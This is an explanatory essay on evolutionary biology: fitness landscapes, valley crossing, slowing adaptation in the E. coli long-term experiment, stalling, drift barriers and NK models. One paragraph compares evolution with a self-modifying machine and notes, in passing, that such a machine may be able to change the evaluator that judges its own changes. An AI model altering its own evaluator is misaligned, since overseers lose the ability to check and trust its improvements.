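# Open-endedness and the limits of adaptability in evolving and self-modifying systems

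## What do open-endedness, adaptation and adaptability mean?

Open-endedness is the continuing production of new kinds of things by a process with no settled end state. The standard example is life on Earth, where evolution started with single cells and went on to produce many-celled bodies, eyes, wings and flowers. The idea is most closely associated with artificial life, a field whose researchers try to build lifelike processes in software and chemistry. In *Open-Ended Evolution*, Taylor, Bedau and colleagues (2016) loosely define an open-ended system as one that can keep producing novel organisms and does not settle into a state where nothing fundamentally new appears, so a single new adaptation does not qualify. They prefer "ongoing" to "perpetual" because nothing in a finite world lasts for ever.

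Evolution looks less inventive when we examine individual populations. They improve more and more slowly, keep faulty parts, remain stuck with old designs, or die out. Understanding how both descriptions can be true requires some concepts from population genetics, the study of how genetic variants spread and disappear.

### How selection works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* lists variation, inheritance and reproduction among the conditions for evolution by natural selection. For example, some wolves have longer legs than others and catch prey that the rest narrowly miss. They therefore raise more cubs, which inherit their longer legs. Over many generations, the typical wolf's legs become longer. Nobody chooses this change, and mutations, the chance alterations in DNA that supply new variants, do not arise because they would be useful.

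An organism's genotype is its set of genes, and its phenotype is the traits that genes and development produce. The rules that link the two are called the genotype-phenotype map. Mutation changes the genotype, while selection acts on the phenotype, so the map determines what effect a mutation can have. In living things the map is largely modular. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* (Kim, Ardell and Kryazhimskiy, 2026) points out that most mutations affect only a few traits. A module, such as the machinery a cell uses to build proteins, can therefore change partly independently of the rest.

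Fitness means expected reproductive success in a given environment, and biologists usually measure it relative to a competitor. The definition refers to expected success because lightning can kill even the fittest wolf in a pack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens its discussion of fitness with Herbert Spencer's 1864 slogan that the fittest survive, which would be true by definition if "fittest" meant only "those that survived".

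Luck of this kind, summed over a population, produces genetic drift: random change in the frequency of variants, stronger in small populations. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, give the standard formula for the chance that the descendants of one new mutant eventually take over a population of N individuals:

π = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

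Here s is the mutant's fitness minus everyone else's. For a mutation that raises fitness by 5 per cent in a large population, π is about 0.095, so chance eliminates even this very useful mutation roughly nine times in ten. A mutation with no effect takes over with probability 1/N, and a harmful one can also take over if N is small.

The effect of a mutation often depends on which other genes are present, which biologists call epistasis. Epistasis shapes the fitness landscape, a map from genotypes to fitness in which neighbours differ by one mutation. If every mutation had the same effect regardless of the other genes, the landscape would have a single peak, and selection could climb to it from anywhere. Epistasis can create several peaks with valleys between them. *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* describes how a population under selection then tends to take the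 steepest way up until it is near a local peak, which may not be the highest.

### Novelty, adaptation and adaptability

Novelty is a form or function not previously present in the system, useful or not. Adaptation is a rise in fitness through selection of heritable variants. Adaptability, which biologists call evolvability, is the capacity to produce and retain further improvements. In everyday speech, people use "evolving" for all three, but each can occur without the others.

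An experiment on the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* shows novelty without adaptation or detectable adaptability in the cell's protein-building machinery. In *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection*, Venkataram, Monasky and colleagues (2020) studied bacteria engineered to replace a protein essential to that machinery with another species' version. The version from *Yersinia enterocolitica* differs from the native protein at 24 positions and gave its new host a fitness disadvantage of about 3 per cent per generation. The researchers let ten populations of this strain evolve for 1,000 generations and sequenced six. They found no adaptive mutations in the protein-building machinery, although other parts of the cell improved. The experiment doesn't show how often harmful novelties arise in nature, because people introduced this one.

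A more badly damaged strain in the same experiment shows adaptation without novelty. Its replacement protein, a reconstructed ancestral version, lowered fitness by 34 per cent. One mutation in a gene for another part of the machinery recovered 8 per cent. Selection favoured the mutation, but the cell only regained some of what it had lost and gained no new function. By the end of the experiment, repairs to the machinery had almost stopped in such populations, so the module no longer showed much adaptability either.

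Adaptability on its own is harder to see because it is a capacity that may go unused. For example, proteins that hold their shape well at high temperatures tolerate a wider range of mutations than fragile ones, which gives them more ways to evolve new functions. But a cell with such a protein does not necessarily do anything new or reproduce faster.

Adaptability does not guarantee open-endedness either. An enzyme may have many possible mutations that would speed up the reaction it already catalyzes, but none that would let it catalyze a different one. It could keep improving for a long time without gaining a new function.

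### Four kinds of failure

Adaptation slows when each further improvement takes longer or is smaller. In the two most damaged strains of the *E. coli* experiment, mutations detected within the first 300 generations gave an average advantage of 3.7 per cent, and those detected later gave 1.6 per cent, so adaptation had slowed but not stopped.

Stalling, a more specific term from Venkataram and colleagues, means that a part stops improving even though mutations that would improve it exist. It is difficult to establish that such mutations exist, because a part that never changes may simply have no improvements left. The researchers saw no repairs to the protein-building machinery in the strains with mild defects, and they leave open whether such repairs were unavailable or only too rare or too weak to show up.

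A lineage is trapped when every small step from its present design lowers fitness or leaves it unchanged, although better designs exist elsewhere on the landscape. This differs from a stalled part, which a small step would improve but the population fails to take that step. To demonstrate trapping, a biologist has to know the fitness of the neighbouring genotypes and of at least one better genotype further off.

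Exhaustion occurs when a system as a whole stops producing new kinds of things. The workshop report by Taylor and colleagues includes a likely example from Steen Rasmussen's work on protocells, which are minimal self-reproducing chemical containers. In simulations of his design, evolution could adjust only the rate of the protocell's metabolism.

People arguing about the "limits of evolution" often mistake evidence of one of these failures for evidence of another. When a population's fitness curve flattens, adaptation has slowed, but the population may still be finding small improvements, so it has not necessarily reached a trap. It may even acquire a new way of life while its growth rate hardly changes. In the protocell, by contrast, fitness can rise while nothing new appears. A module can stall while the cell containing it improves quickly. Similarly, the fact that one lineage is stuck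 on its peak or extinct is little evidence that the biosphere around it has run out of novelty.

### A trap with two genes

The smallest possible trap needs two genes. Suppose everyone in a population has genotype ab, with fitness 1.00, and the genes can mutate from a to A and from b to B. Ab has fitness 0.95, aB has 0.97, and the double mutant AB has 1.20. If the genes acted independently, AB would have a fitness of about 0.92, the product of the two single mutants' fitnesses. The difference is due to epistasis. A lowers fitness next to b but raises it next to B, and the effect of B depends on A in the same way. *Bistability in two-locus models with selection, mutation, and recombination* (Park and Krug, 2010) calls this pattern reciprocal sign epistasis. It gives the fitness landscape two peaks, ab and AB, with a valley between them.

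Selection alone cannot take the population from ab to AB. An Ab lineage shrinks by 5 per cent a generation relative to ab, so after 100 generations it has less than a hundredth of its original share. The aB lineage keeps about a twentieth. A and B would be valuable together, but this does not help either lineage, because the number of offspring an organism leaves depends on its current fitness.

Drift can carry a small population across the valley. By the formula above, a new aB mutant has about a one in 38 chance of taking over a population of 20. The chance falls to about one in 6,500 in a population of 100 and is practically zero in a population of 1,000. Once aB has taken over, the step to AB raises fitness.

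Large populations have another way. Both mutations could occur in a single birth, but that is very rare. More often the double mutant arises in two steps, because mutation keeps producing a few Ab and aB individuals and one of these short-lived lineages may pick up the missing mutation before it dies out. Geneticists call this stochastic tunnelling. Assume that individuals reproduce asexually and that each gene mutates once in a million births. Rough arithmetic with the formulas of Ochs and Desai then gives these average waits for a successful crossing:

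| Population size | Main route | Approximate wait, in generations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | drift | 1.6 million |
| 200 | tunnelling, rarely | 230 million |
| 1,000,000 | tunnelling | 47,000 |

A population of intermediate size fares worst because it is too large for luck to override selection and too small to produce many double mutants. Ochs and Desai found a related dip when they added a rival mutation that is immediately useful but leads to a dead end. Populations of intermediate size were the most likely to acquire this rival mutation, and both smaller and larger ones crossed the valley more often.

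*Rare events in population genetics* (Altland, Fischer and colleagues, 2010) explains that recombination, the reshuffling of genes between parents, can both create and break up the AB combination. An Ab parent and an aB parent can have AB offspring without any further mutation, but if an AB individual mates with ab, recombination can split the combination up again. While AB is rare, nearly all its mates are ab. If recombination separates the pair with probability r, the number of AB individuals changes by a factor of about 1.20 × (1 − r) each generation. For AB to spread in a very large population, this factor has to exceed 1, so r must stay below about 0.17, which agrees with Park and Krug's threshold. Genes on different chromosomes have r = 0.5, so the number of AB individuals falls by about 40% each generation, even though AB is the fittest genotype.

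A little recombination can help when the first appearance of AB depends on chance. If both single mutants are 4 per cent less fit, the wait is shortest when r is about 0.06, according to the formulas of Altland and colleagues. It is then somewhat less than a fifth shorter than without recombination. This is a modest gain, and too much recombination can prevent the crossing altogether.

Recombination also reverses the effect of population size. Larger asexual populations tunnel sooner. *Evolutionary Hysteresis* (Piszkin and Vural, 2025) analyses a similar two-gene model in which the genes recombine freely, and there the rate of escape falls exponentially as the population grows.

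A fitness landscape depends on the environment, so a change in the environment can remove the valley. Suppose a warm spell raises the fitness of aB to 1.03. B now spreads by ordinary selection, then A spreads on top of it, and when the old conditions return the population is already on the AB peak. *Have you tried turning it off and on again?* discusses this as a practical technique for laboratory evolution, in which altered conditions make harmful intermediates neutral or useful. Random fluctuations can have a similar effect. In Piszkin and Vural's model, moderate environmental noise raised the average fitness of a population held back by epistasis, but with too much noise the population could not keep up.

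The experimental evidence is suggestive. In *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, self-copying computer programs evolved under conditions that punished one of their functions. When the punishment was removed, they reached higher fitness than programs that had evolved without it all along. One of two possible explanations is that the punishment temporarily removed a fitness valley that had blocked the way to a higher peak.

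Real organisms meet such valleys. *Dynamic RNA Fitness Landscapes of a Group I Ribozyme* cites earlier work on small RNA molecules that found several peaks separated by mutations that left no detectable activity, with no obvious path between them. Valleys are also crossed in nature. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* (2026) mentions double mutations of this kind, harmful at first and then helpful, in cancers, in microbes and behind waves of pandemic disease.

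### An evolving population and a machine that rewrites itself

A self-modifying machine changes the code, parameters or procedures that determine its later behaviour. It resembles an evolving population in that versions differ, each passes most of its make-up to the next, and some test determines which version stays. But a population has many individuals, and a bad mutation usually harms only its carriers. A machine that overwrites itself is one individual, so a bad change can damage all of it, including whatever proposes the next change, unless it has kept a copy. (If it keeps and tests many copies, it becomes more like a population.) A machine may also choose its changes for a reason, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they would help. In the two-gene trap, it could in principle write A and B together and never enter the valley, if it had correctly predicted what the pair would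 do. Human technology is a partial precedent, since Taylor and colleagues list intentionally directed progress among its differences from biological evolution. In a population, survival and reproduction do the testing, and many individuals fail. A machine needs an evaluator to decide whether a changed version counts as better, and the machine may be able to change the evaluator too.

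## Why does adaptation slow while improvements are still possible?

The most detailed record of adaptation slowing down comes from the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, which the microbiologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli*, partly to learn how long fitness can keep rising in a constant environment. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (Lenski 2017) describes the routine. The bacteria live in flasks of a simple medium in which glucose runs out first. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population to a fresh flask, where the cells multiply until the glucose is gone. This 100-fold regrowth takes about 6.6 doublings, so each population goes through roughly 2,400 generations a year. The bacteria do not exchange genes, so all their variation comes from new mutations.

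The researchers also freeze samples at regular intervals. Frozen bacteria revive when thawed, so a population can compete against its own ancestors. To measure fitness, the researchers mix the two types in a flask, let them grow, and count both at the start and at the end. A harmless genetic marker makes one type form red colonies and the other white ones. Fitness is the ratio of the two growth rates:

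w = ln(A₁/A₀) / ln(B₁/B₀)

Here A₀ and A₁ are the numbers of evolved cells before and after the contest, and B₀ and B₁ are the numbers of ancestral cells. Suppose the two types start in equal numbers and the mixture grows 100-fold. If w is 1.7, the ancestor multiplies about 21-fold and the evolved bacteria about 179-fold, so the evolved type makes up nearly nine-tenths of the cells at the end of the day.

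Fitness rose in steps during about the first 2,000 generations, as mutations with large benefits took over one after another. After that, fitness rose much more slowly. By generation 50,000, a typical population was about 70 per cent fitter than the ancestor.

### A curve with a ceiling and a curve without one

A flattening curve may mean that a population is approaching a maximum. It may also mean that the gains keep shrinking but never stop. In 2013 Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted an equation to each possibility, and Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, put both to a further test. The curve with a ceiling is a hyperbola, with t standing for generations:

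w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)

As t grows, the fraction approaches 0.7007, so fitness can never exceed about 1.70. The alternative is a power law, which has no maximum:

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

| Generation | Fitness on the hyperbola | Fitness on the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The power law passes the hyperbola's ceiling at around generation 52,000, but its own gains become very small. It adds 0.19 to fitness in the first 1,000 generations and only about 0.003 in the 1,000 generations after the fifty-thousandth. Once the experiment is well under way, raising fitness by another 10 per cent means multiplying the experiment's total age by about 2.7. Differentiating the equation gives the rate of gain in terms of current fitness:

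dw/dt ≈ 0.00049 × w^(−9.5)

The rate therefore falls very steeply as fitness rises, without ever reaching zero.

The hyperbola and the power law both fit the first 50,000 generations well, though the power law fits better. Their forecasts differ more. When Wiser and his co-authors fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted later improvement accurately, while the hyperbola predicted too little. Lenski and colleagues then obtained 1,113 usable measurements from nine of the populations at generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. They excluded the other three because the standard contest no longer worked for them, in one case because the bacteria had evolved the ability to feed on citrate. The opponent was a strain from generation 40,000, which was close enough in fitness for small differences to show up over three days.

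Average fitness rose by 5.1 per cent between generations 40,000 and 60,000, while the power law had predicted 3.9 per cent and the hyperbola 1.3 per cent. The researchers had fitted both curves to data that ran up to generation 50,000, so only the last 10,000 generations were new. Fitness rose by 2.7 per cent in those generations, while the power law had predicted 1.7 per cent and the hyperbola 0.5 per cent. The power law's error over the full interval was barely statistically significant (p = 0.035). It predicted too little improvement, so a curve that flattened even sooner would have done worse.

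These measurements are strong evidence against a ceiling at 1.70, but they don't rule out a higher one. A population following the power law would take about 20 million generations, or some 8,500 years of daily transfers, to reach a fitness of 3, so the existing data couldn't reveal a ceiling at that level. The power law must also fail eventually, since no cell can divide infinitely fast. That may be far off, because when Wiser and his co-authors extended the curve by millions of generations, the predicted growth rates stayed within the range that some bacteria reach in ideal conditions.

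The shape of such a curve can also depend on how researchers calculate fitness. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) compared the advantage per generation of the ancestor, which the experiment reports, with the advantage per daily cycle. In their simulation, a population first evolved to start growing sooner after each transfer and to grow faster, while it slowly became worse at turning food into new cells. Its fitness per cycle levelled off early, but its fitness per generation kept rising. The less efficient descendants used up the food sooner, so the ancestor completed fewer doublings when the two competed, and dividing the same daily advantage by fewer doublings gives a larger number.

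Fink and Manhart then recalculated fitness from the real *E. coli* data and found the same long-term trend with both measures, so the continuing rise is unlikely to be an artefact of the calculation. But the ranking of the populations differed between the two measures at almost every time point, and even the fittest population overall was different.

### Why later improvements are worth less

A shortage of mutations does not explain the slowing, since each population has had billions of them. The genomes also show that selection remains active. Some mutations change a protein and others do not. If neither kind affected fitness, the ratio of the first to the second would be about 1, after correcting for the number of places where each can occur. According to Lenski, the ratio was above 10 in the first 500 generations and has stayed above 2 since, so useful mutations are still spreading.

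The remaining improvements help less than earlier ones did, partly because of diminishing-returns epistasis, in which the same beneficial mutation gives a smaller advantage in a fitter organism. As a simple example, suppose a cell's output is a/(1 + a), where a is the activity of one enzyme. Doubling a from 1 to 2 raises output by 33 per cent, doubling it again adds 20 per cent, and a third doubling adds 11 per cent. Each mutation doubles the enzyme's activity, but other steps in the cell increasingly limit the gain in output.

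Microbiologists have found in many species that unfit genotypes tend to improve more than fit ones. Diminishing returns would explain this pattern, which is called the rule of declining adaptability. *Idiosyncratic evolvability among single-point ribosomal mutants towards multi-aminoglycoside resistance* (Sánchez-Maroto, Devin and colleagues, 2025) reviews the proposed causes. An enzyme's benefit may level off, as in the example. Mutations in apparently unrelated genes may also improve the same cellular process, which can improve only so much. Some biologists go further and argue that a mutation's benefit depends on the organism's overall fitness, regardless of which genes produced it.

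A rival explanation is regression to the mean, which doesn't require systematic diminishing returns. Suppose every mutation replaced an organism's fitness with a number drawn at random between 0.7 and 1.3. Five-sixths of mutations would improve an organism at 0.8, by an average of 0.25, but only one-sixth would improve an organism at 1.2, by an average of 0.05. Adaptability would decline as fitness rose, even though fitness has no influence on the draw. Real mutations are not this random, but if their effects vary erratically from one genetic background to another, regression to the mean will cause some decline by itself.

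A mutation's effect can vary erratically from strain to strain. Venkataram and colleagues put one mutation from their experiment into all six founding strains. It raised the fitness of one strain by 5.9 per cent, severely harmed another and had no measurable effect in the other four. If such variation is common, some genotypes should also depart sharply from the general rule, and Sánchez-Maroto and colleagues found some that do. They took five strains of *E. coli*, each resistant to the antibiotic streptomycin through a different mutation in the same gene, and exposed them to lethal doses of four related antibiotics. Strains that were initially more susceptible tended to gain more resistance, as the rule predicts. But 5 of the 20 combinations of strain and drug produced no resistant mutants, and initial susceptibility did not predict which.

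The Long-Term Evolution Experiment also has an exception, the population Ara+1. It had the lowest fitness of the nine populations at generation 40,000 and should have had the most room to improve, but it gained only 2.5 per cent over the next 20,000 generations, less than any other. Lenski and colleagues conclude that it has moved into a part of the fitness landscape with fewer or smaller improvements. They conjecture that the cause was a mobile piece of DNA that was unusually active in this population, because such elements tend to disable genes and leave less scope for fine adjustment.

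The rule is also unreliable between species. In *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*, N'Guessan, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept populations of fission yeast for 10,000 generations under the same conditions as an earlier experiment on budding yeast. The ten populations that survived contamination and pipetting errors all became fitter than their ancestor, but they gained less than budding yeast, even though budding yeast had started out much fitter. The researchers suggest that budding yeast had more ways to adapt to the low-oxygen cultures because its ancestors had long exploited such conditions. They measured fitness only at the start and the end, so their results do not show whether fission yeast's adaptation slowed in between. Initial fitness may be a fair guide to how much related strains will improve, but the two yeasts differ in much more than their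 starting fitness.

### Improvements that compete with each other

Competition between beneficial mutations can also slow adaptation. Without recombination, two beneficial mutations that arise in different cells cannot combine in one descendant. One lineage can take over only by displacing the other, and the displaced lineage's improvement is lost. Biologists call this clonal interference.

Suppose a mutation that gives a 2 per cent advantage per generation appears in a population of 500,000 and survives the first generations, when it could easily be lost by chance. It would need roughly 650 generations to reach half the population. After 300 generations, when fewer than one cell in a thousand carries it, a mutation with a 5 per cent advantage appears in a cell without it. The second mutation needs only about 260 generations to reach half the population. The first peaks at about 7 per cent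 and then dies out, even though it was useful throughout. For the population to benefit from it, it would have to arise again in a descendant of the cell that had the second mutation.

The same arithmetic shows why diminishing returns slow adaptation so much. When the benefit of a typical mutation halves, each takeover adds half as much fitness and takes twice as long, so the rate of gain falls to about a quarter. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski built a simple model from diminishing returns and clonal interference, in which fitness follows a power law over time. Clonal interference also limits the value of a larger supply of mutations, because many of the extra ones compete with each other. This may partly explain why populations that evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher gained fitness only slightly faster, although they also carried more harmful mutations.

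### How a module stalls

Clonal interference can make a module stall, and Venkataram and colleagues designed their experiment on the protein-building machinery of *E. coli* to detect such stalling. They replaced elongation factor Tu, a protein that brings amino acids to the ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins. Besides the two strains described earlier, the experiment included three more with foreign versions of the protein and a control with the native one, for a total of 60 populations. The populations evolved for 1,000 generations in a rich medium, where fast growth depends on fast and accurate protein production. The researchers sequenced six populations of each strain every 100 generations.

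The machinery comprises about 4 per cent of the bacterium's genes. It received 21 per cent of the mutations that the researchers classified as adaptive, but only in the strains with serious defects:

| Source of the protein | Initial fitness relative to the control, per generation | Adaptive mutations in the machinery | Duplications of the replaced gene's region |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* (control) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
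| *Salmonella typhimurium* | +0.5% | 0 | 0 |
| *Yersinia enterocolitica* | −3.0% | 0 | 0 |
| *Vibrio cholerae* | −19.0% | 5 | 3 |
| Reconstructed ancestor | −34.4% | 10 | 6 |
| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | −35.0% | 12 | 2 |

Excluding duplications, 14 of the 27 mutations in the machinery spread through their entire populations, and 13 lost out to competing lineages. Twelve of the 14 spread in their population's first takeover. They took over by generation 300 on average, and only one took over after generation 600. Mutations elsewhere in the genome took over later, at generation 600 on average. After about one repair per population, the machinery almost stopped improving.

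The early repairs outcompeted other mutations because they were unusually beneficial. A mutation in the *Pseudomonas* strain, for instance, raised fitness by 6.5 per cent, more than the populations with mild or no defects gained in the entire experiment. Once a population had made a repair of this size, the remaining repairs were probably rarer or smaller, and they had to compete with useful mutations in the rest of the genome. Theorists describe the outcome with an "emergent neutrality threshold". A mutation whose benefit is well above the threshold can spread because of that benefit, while the fate of one below it depends mainly on the other mutations in the cell where it arises. If that cell belongs to a losing lineage, the mutation disappears. The threshold depends on the number and size of the useful mutations available across the whole genome, so possible improvements in one module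 can stall adaptation in another.

Alternatively, the machinery may have reached a local peak after one repair. The researchers give three reasons to doubt this. At least three of the six *Vibrio* populations never completed a repair, although the same strain completed one in other flasks. In three populations, a second repair began to spread before a lineage with mutations outside the machinery outcompeted it. And in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, where the machinery began undamaged, two of its genes have acquired useful mutations. The researchers concede that a suitable pattern of epistasis could explain each observation separately. The second repairs seem the most persuasive evidence, because the improvement was present in the population and selection failed to keep it.

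Estimates of how much fitness is lost to stalling range widely. Of the 20 populations with the most severe defects, 13 finished less fit than the control, by about 0.5 per cent on average. Bacteria with fully working machinery should at least have matched the control, so stalling reduced fitness in those populations by at least roughly this much. At the other extreme, one *Vibrio* population acquired no mutations in the known genes of the machinery and may still have the full 19 per cent fitness loss from its original defect. The loss would be smaller if mutations in other genes had compensated for the defect.

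A stalled module can start improving again. Mutations in two genes, one for potassium transport and one for making the hair-like fibres on the cell's surface, appeared to be useful in every strain. They were among the first to spread in strains with little damage to their protein-building machinery. In the two most damaged strains they spread much later, usually after a repair to the machinery. The experiment ended too soon to show whether the machinery itself would eventually start improving again.

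### Can modules improve together?

Kim and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out what happens after stalling. They gave an organism two modules, with x₁ and x₂ measuring how far each is from its optimum, and let fitness fall with the square of each distance:

F = −(x₁/a₁)² − (x₂/a₂)²

Each useful mutation moves one module a small step δ towards its optimum. Its benefit is approximately 2δ|x|/a², where x is the module's distance from its optimum and a smaller a means stronger selection on that module. As the module improves, the benefit of each useful mutation shrinks and fewer useful mutations remain.

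Suppose a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, and both modules start at a distance of 0.4 from their optima. A step in module 1 raises fitness by 0.8 per cent, and a step in module 2 raises it by 3.2 per cent. In a large asexual population, lineages that improve module 2 outcompete nearly all others, so module 1 stalls. Once module 2 is 0.1 from its optimum, its steps also raise fitness by only 0.8 per cent. From then on neither module can pull far ahead, because its mutations would then raise fitness less than the other's. Both continue to improve, with module 2 staying about four times closer to its optimum. Kim and colleagues call this state module-selection balance. It also arises in populations with recombination, but more slowly, because useful mutations in one module do less to block those in the other.

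The balance depends on mutations that affect only some of an organism's traits. When every mutation affected both traits, the trait under stronger selection moved towards its optimum exponentially faster, and the gap in relative performance between the two kept widening.

If real bacteria behave like the modular model, useful mutations should cluster in a few genes at first, while most modules are stalled, and later spread over many. Kim and colleagues tested this with 1,464 mutations from six populations of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment. They calculated an effective number of target genes, which is 85 if the mutations are spread evenly over 85 genes and lower if some genes have more mutations than others. This number rose from about 55 at the start to about 85 by generation 17,500 and stayed roughly level afterward. Fitness gains slowed markedly at about the same time.

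This evidence agrees with the theory but is indirect. The researchers counted mutated genes and did not measure how well any module worked. The targets would also spread out if the best mutations in a few highly rewarding genes had already been used up, whether or not the modules had settled into a constant ratio. A direct test would have to track the performance of several modules over thousands of generations, and such data are hard to obtain.

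### The drift barrier

Small improvements can also fail when there are no better ones to compete with, because drift can outweigh them. By the formula given earlier, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.01 per cent in a population of 1,000 has a chance of about 0.00110 of taking over, barely above the 0.00100 of a mutation with no effect. An equally small harmful mutation has a chance of about 0.00090, so selection has little effect on which of them spreads. In a population of a million, the same useful mutation has a chance of 0.0002, which is 200 times that of a mutation with no effect, and the harmful one has practically no chance.

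As a rule of thumb, selection can act effectively on a mutation only if its benefit exceeds about 1/N, where N is the population size. This limit is called the drift barrier. A part may stop improving while the available improvements are still somewhat above this limit, because as it nears perfection, there are more ways to damage it slightly than to improve it. In a population of 1,000, a useful mutation with an effect of 0.1 per cent is about seven times as likely to take over as a harmful one of the same size. If harmful mutations of that size also arise seven times as often, they cancel out the improvements. With an effect of 0.01 per cent, harmful mutations need to be only about 1.2 times as common to cancel them out. The part therefore settles a little short of its best form and fluctuates there, however long the population evolves.

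In large microbial populations, clonal interference is usually a much greater obstacle to useful mutations than the drift barrier. Venkataram and colleagues kept at least 500,000 cells at each transfer, so drift alone would have overwhelmed selection only for benefits smaller than about 0.0002 per cent. A repair with a 0.1 per cent benefit would have been far above that barrier, but would still have had little chance of spreading in competition with the later mutations in the most damaged strains, which had an average advantage of 1.6 per cent. The drift barrier matters more in small populations, and wherever recombination lets useful mutations spread without displacing one another.

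### The stagnation paradox

All these limits concern how fast fitness rises, but rising fitness does not necessarily make a population grow faster or larger. *The stagnation paradox* (Kokko, 2021) starts from a theorem by the British geneticist Ronald Fisher, which biologists often summarize as the claim that natural selection raises a population's mean fitness. Many textbooks and papers equate mean fitness with population growth. Together, these ideas imply that the sharks and ginkgoes of the Triassic multiplied extremely slowly compared with today's, which nobody believes.

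Kokko resolves the paradox with a calculation. A million ancestors and a million evolved descendants share a place that can hold only two million individuals, and each descendant leaves 1.7 times as many offspring as each ancestor. After one round of reproduction, there are 740,740 ancestors and 1,259,260 descendants, so the total is still two million. Eventually the ancestors die out. Each descendant then leaves one surviving offspring on average, just as each ancestor did before the descendants appeared.

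What has changed is the environment, because every individual now lives among stronger competitors. Write A for the ancestral type, A′ for the evolved type, E for an environment full of ancestors and E′ for one full of descendants. The change in mean fitness W then has two parts:

W(A′ in E′) − W(A in E) = [W(A′ in E) − W(A in E)] + [W(A′ in E′) − W(A′ in E)]

In the example, this is 1 − 1 = (1.7 − 1) + (1 − 1.7). Fisher's theorem concerns the first bracket, which natural selection makes positive. The second bracket is negative because the evolved type does worse once surrounded by its own kind. Fisher called this the deterioration of the environment.

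The Long-Term Evolution Experiment partly avoids the problem, because the daily transfers give the bacteria room to grow again. Even so, evolved populations produce fewer, larger cells than the ancestor when the two grow in separate flasks, and they outnumber it only when the two compete directly. The experiment's figure of 70 per cent also means something different from the 70 per cent in Kokko's example. Her evolved type increases 1.7-fold relative to its rival. In the flask described earlier, a growth-rate ratio of 1.7 gave the evolved bacteria an increase of about 8.5-fold relative to the ancestor in a single day. Kokko objects to using such ratios at all, because they don't work when a competitor stops growing. If the ancestor's numbers stay constant, the formula divides by zero, and if one type doubles while the other halves, the winner gets a fitness of −1.

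Successive winners need not be better than their distant ancestors. Lenski mentions an experiment by Charlotte Paquin and Julian Adams in which each new type of yeast displaced its predecessor, yet fitness declined over the long run. As in rock, paper, scissors, B can beat A and C can beat B while A beats C. This does not seem to happen in Lenski's own experiment, since hundreds of contests among 21 samples from one of the populations showed no significant departure from a straightforward ranking.

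Competition can also make a whole population less productive. Trees grow tall to avoid being shaded by their neighbours, but a tall forest receives no more sunlight than a low mat of plants would. Growing the wood takes energy that the trees could have put into seeds. Plant breeders have raised yields in some crops by selecting for shorter plants.

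## Why do lineages get trapped in a design or fail to follow change?

The bacteria in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment adapted more slowly over time, but useful mutations were still available to them. A trapped lineage has no useful mutations available, although larger changes could produce a better design. Other lineages have plenty of useful mutations available but die out because their environment changes faster than they can adapt.

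### How peaks multiply

Much of the theory of trapping starts from the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed with colleagues in the late 1980s. N is the number of genes, each of which comes in two versions, 0 and 1. K is the number of other genes that influence how much each gene contributes to fitness. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, writes fitness as the sum of the contributions:

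F = f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N

Each f depends on one gene and its K partners, so K controls the amount of epistasis. Modellers usually choose the contributions at random. With K = 0 there is no epistasis, so the landscape has one peak, and a population reaches it in at most N steps.

Traps can appear as soon as K = 1. Suppose three genes form a ring, and each gene contributes 3 if it and the next gene are both 1, 2 if both are 0, and nothing if they differ.

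| Genotype | Fitness | Fitter neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 6 | none |
| 100, 010, 001 | 2 | 000 and two of the genotypes with two 1s |
| 110, 101, 011 | 3 | 111 |
| 111 | 9 | none |

A population at 000 is trapped, because any mutation cuts its fitness from 6 to 2. A population at 100 can still reach either peak. One useful mutation takes it to 000, and the other two take it to genotypes from which the next step leads to 111, the better peak. If all three are equally likely to spread, the population has a two-thirds chance of ending at 111. If the most useful mutation always spreads, the population ends at 000.

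At the other extreme, K = N − 1, every gene affects every contribution. A single mutation replaces all the contributions with new random numbers, so the fitness of a genotype is unrelated to that of its neighbours. Each genotype is as likely as any of its N neighbours to be the fittest of the group, so it has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being a peak. The expected number of peaks is therefore 2^N/(N + 1). For 20 genes this is about 50,000, compared with a single peak when K = 0.

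### Ways around a peak

A genome with thousands of genes has thousands of possible mutations, and one of them may lead around a valley. Kaznatcheev illustrates this with a third gene. In the two-gene trap described earlier, ab has a fitness of 1.00 and AB has 1.20. Suppose a third gene can mutate from c to C, and that abC has fitness 1.03, AbC 1.06 and ABC 1.10. The population can then climb from abc through abC, AbC and ABC, and lose C to reach ABc at 1.20. This takes four mutations instead of two, but each one raises fitness.

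More genes also mean more peaks where a population can get stuck. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* cites mathematical results on certain random landscapes, in which saddle points, where some steps lead up and others down, far outnumber peaks. But the peaks are numerous too, so a population probably ends on a local peak. Which effect matters more in nature depends on how real genes interact, so it cannot be settled mathematically.

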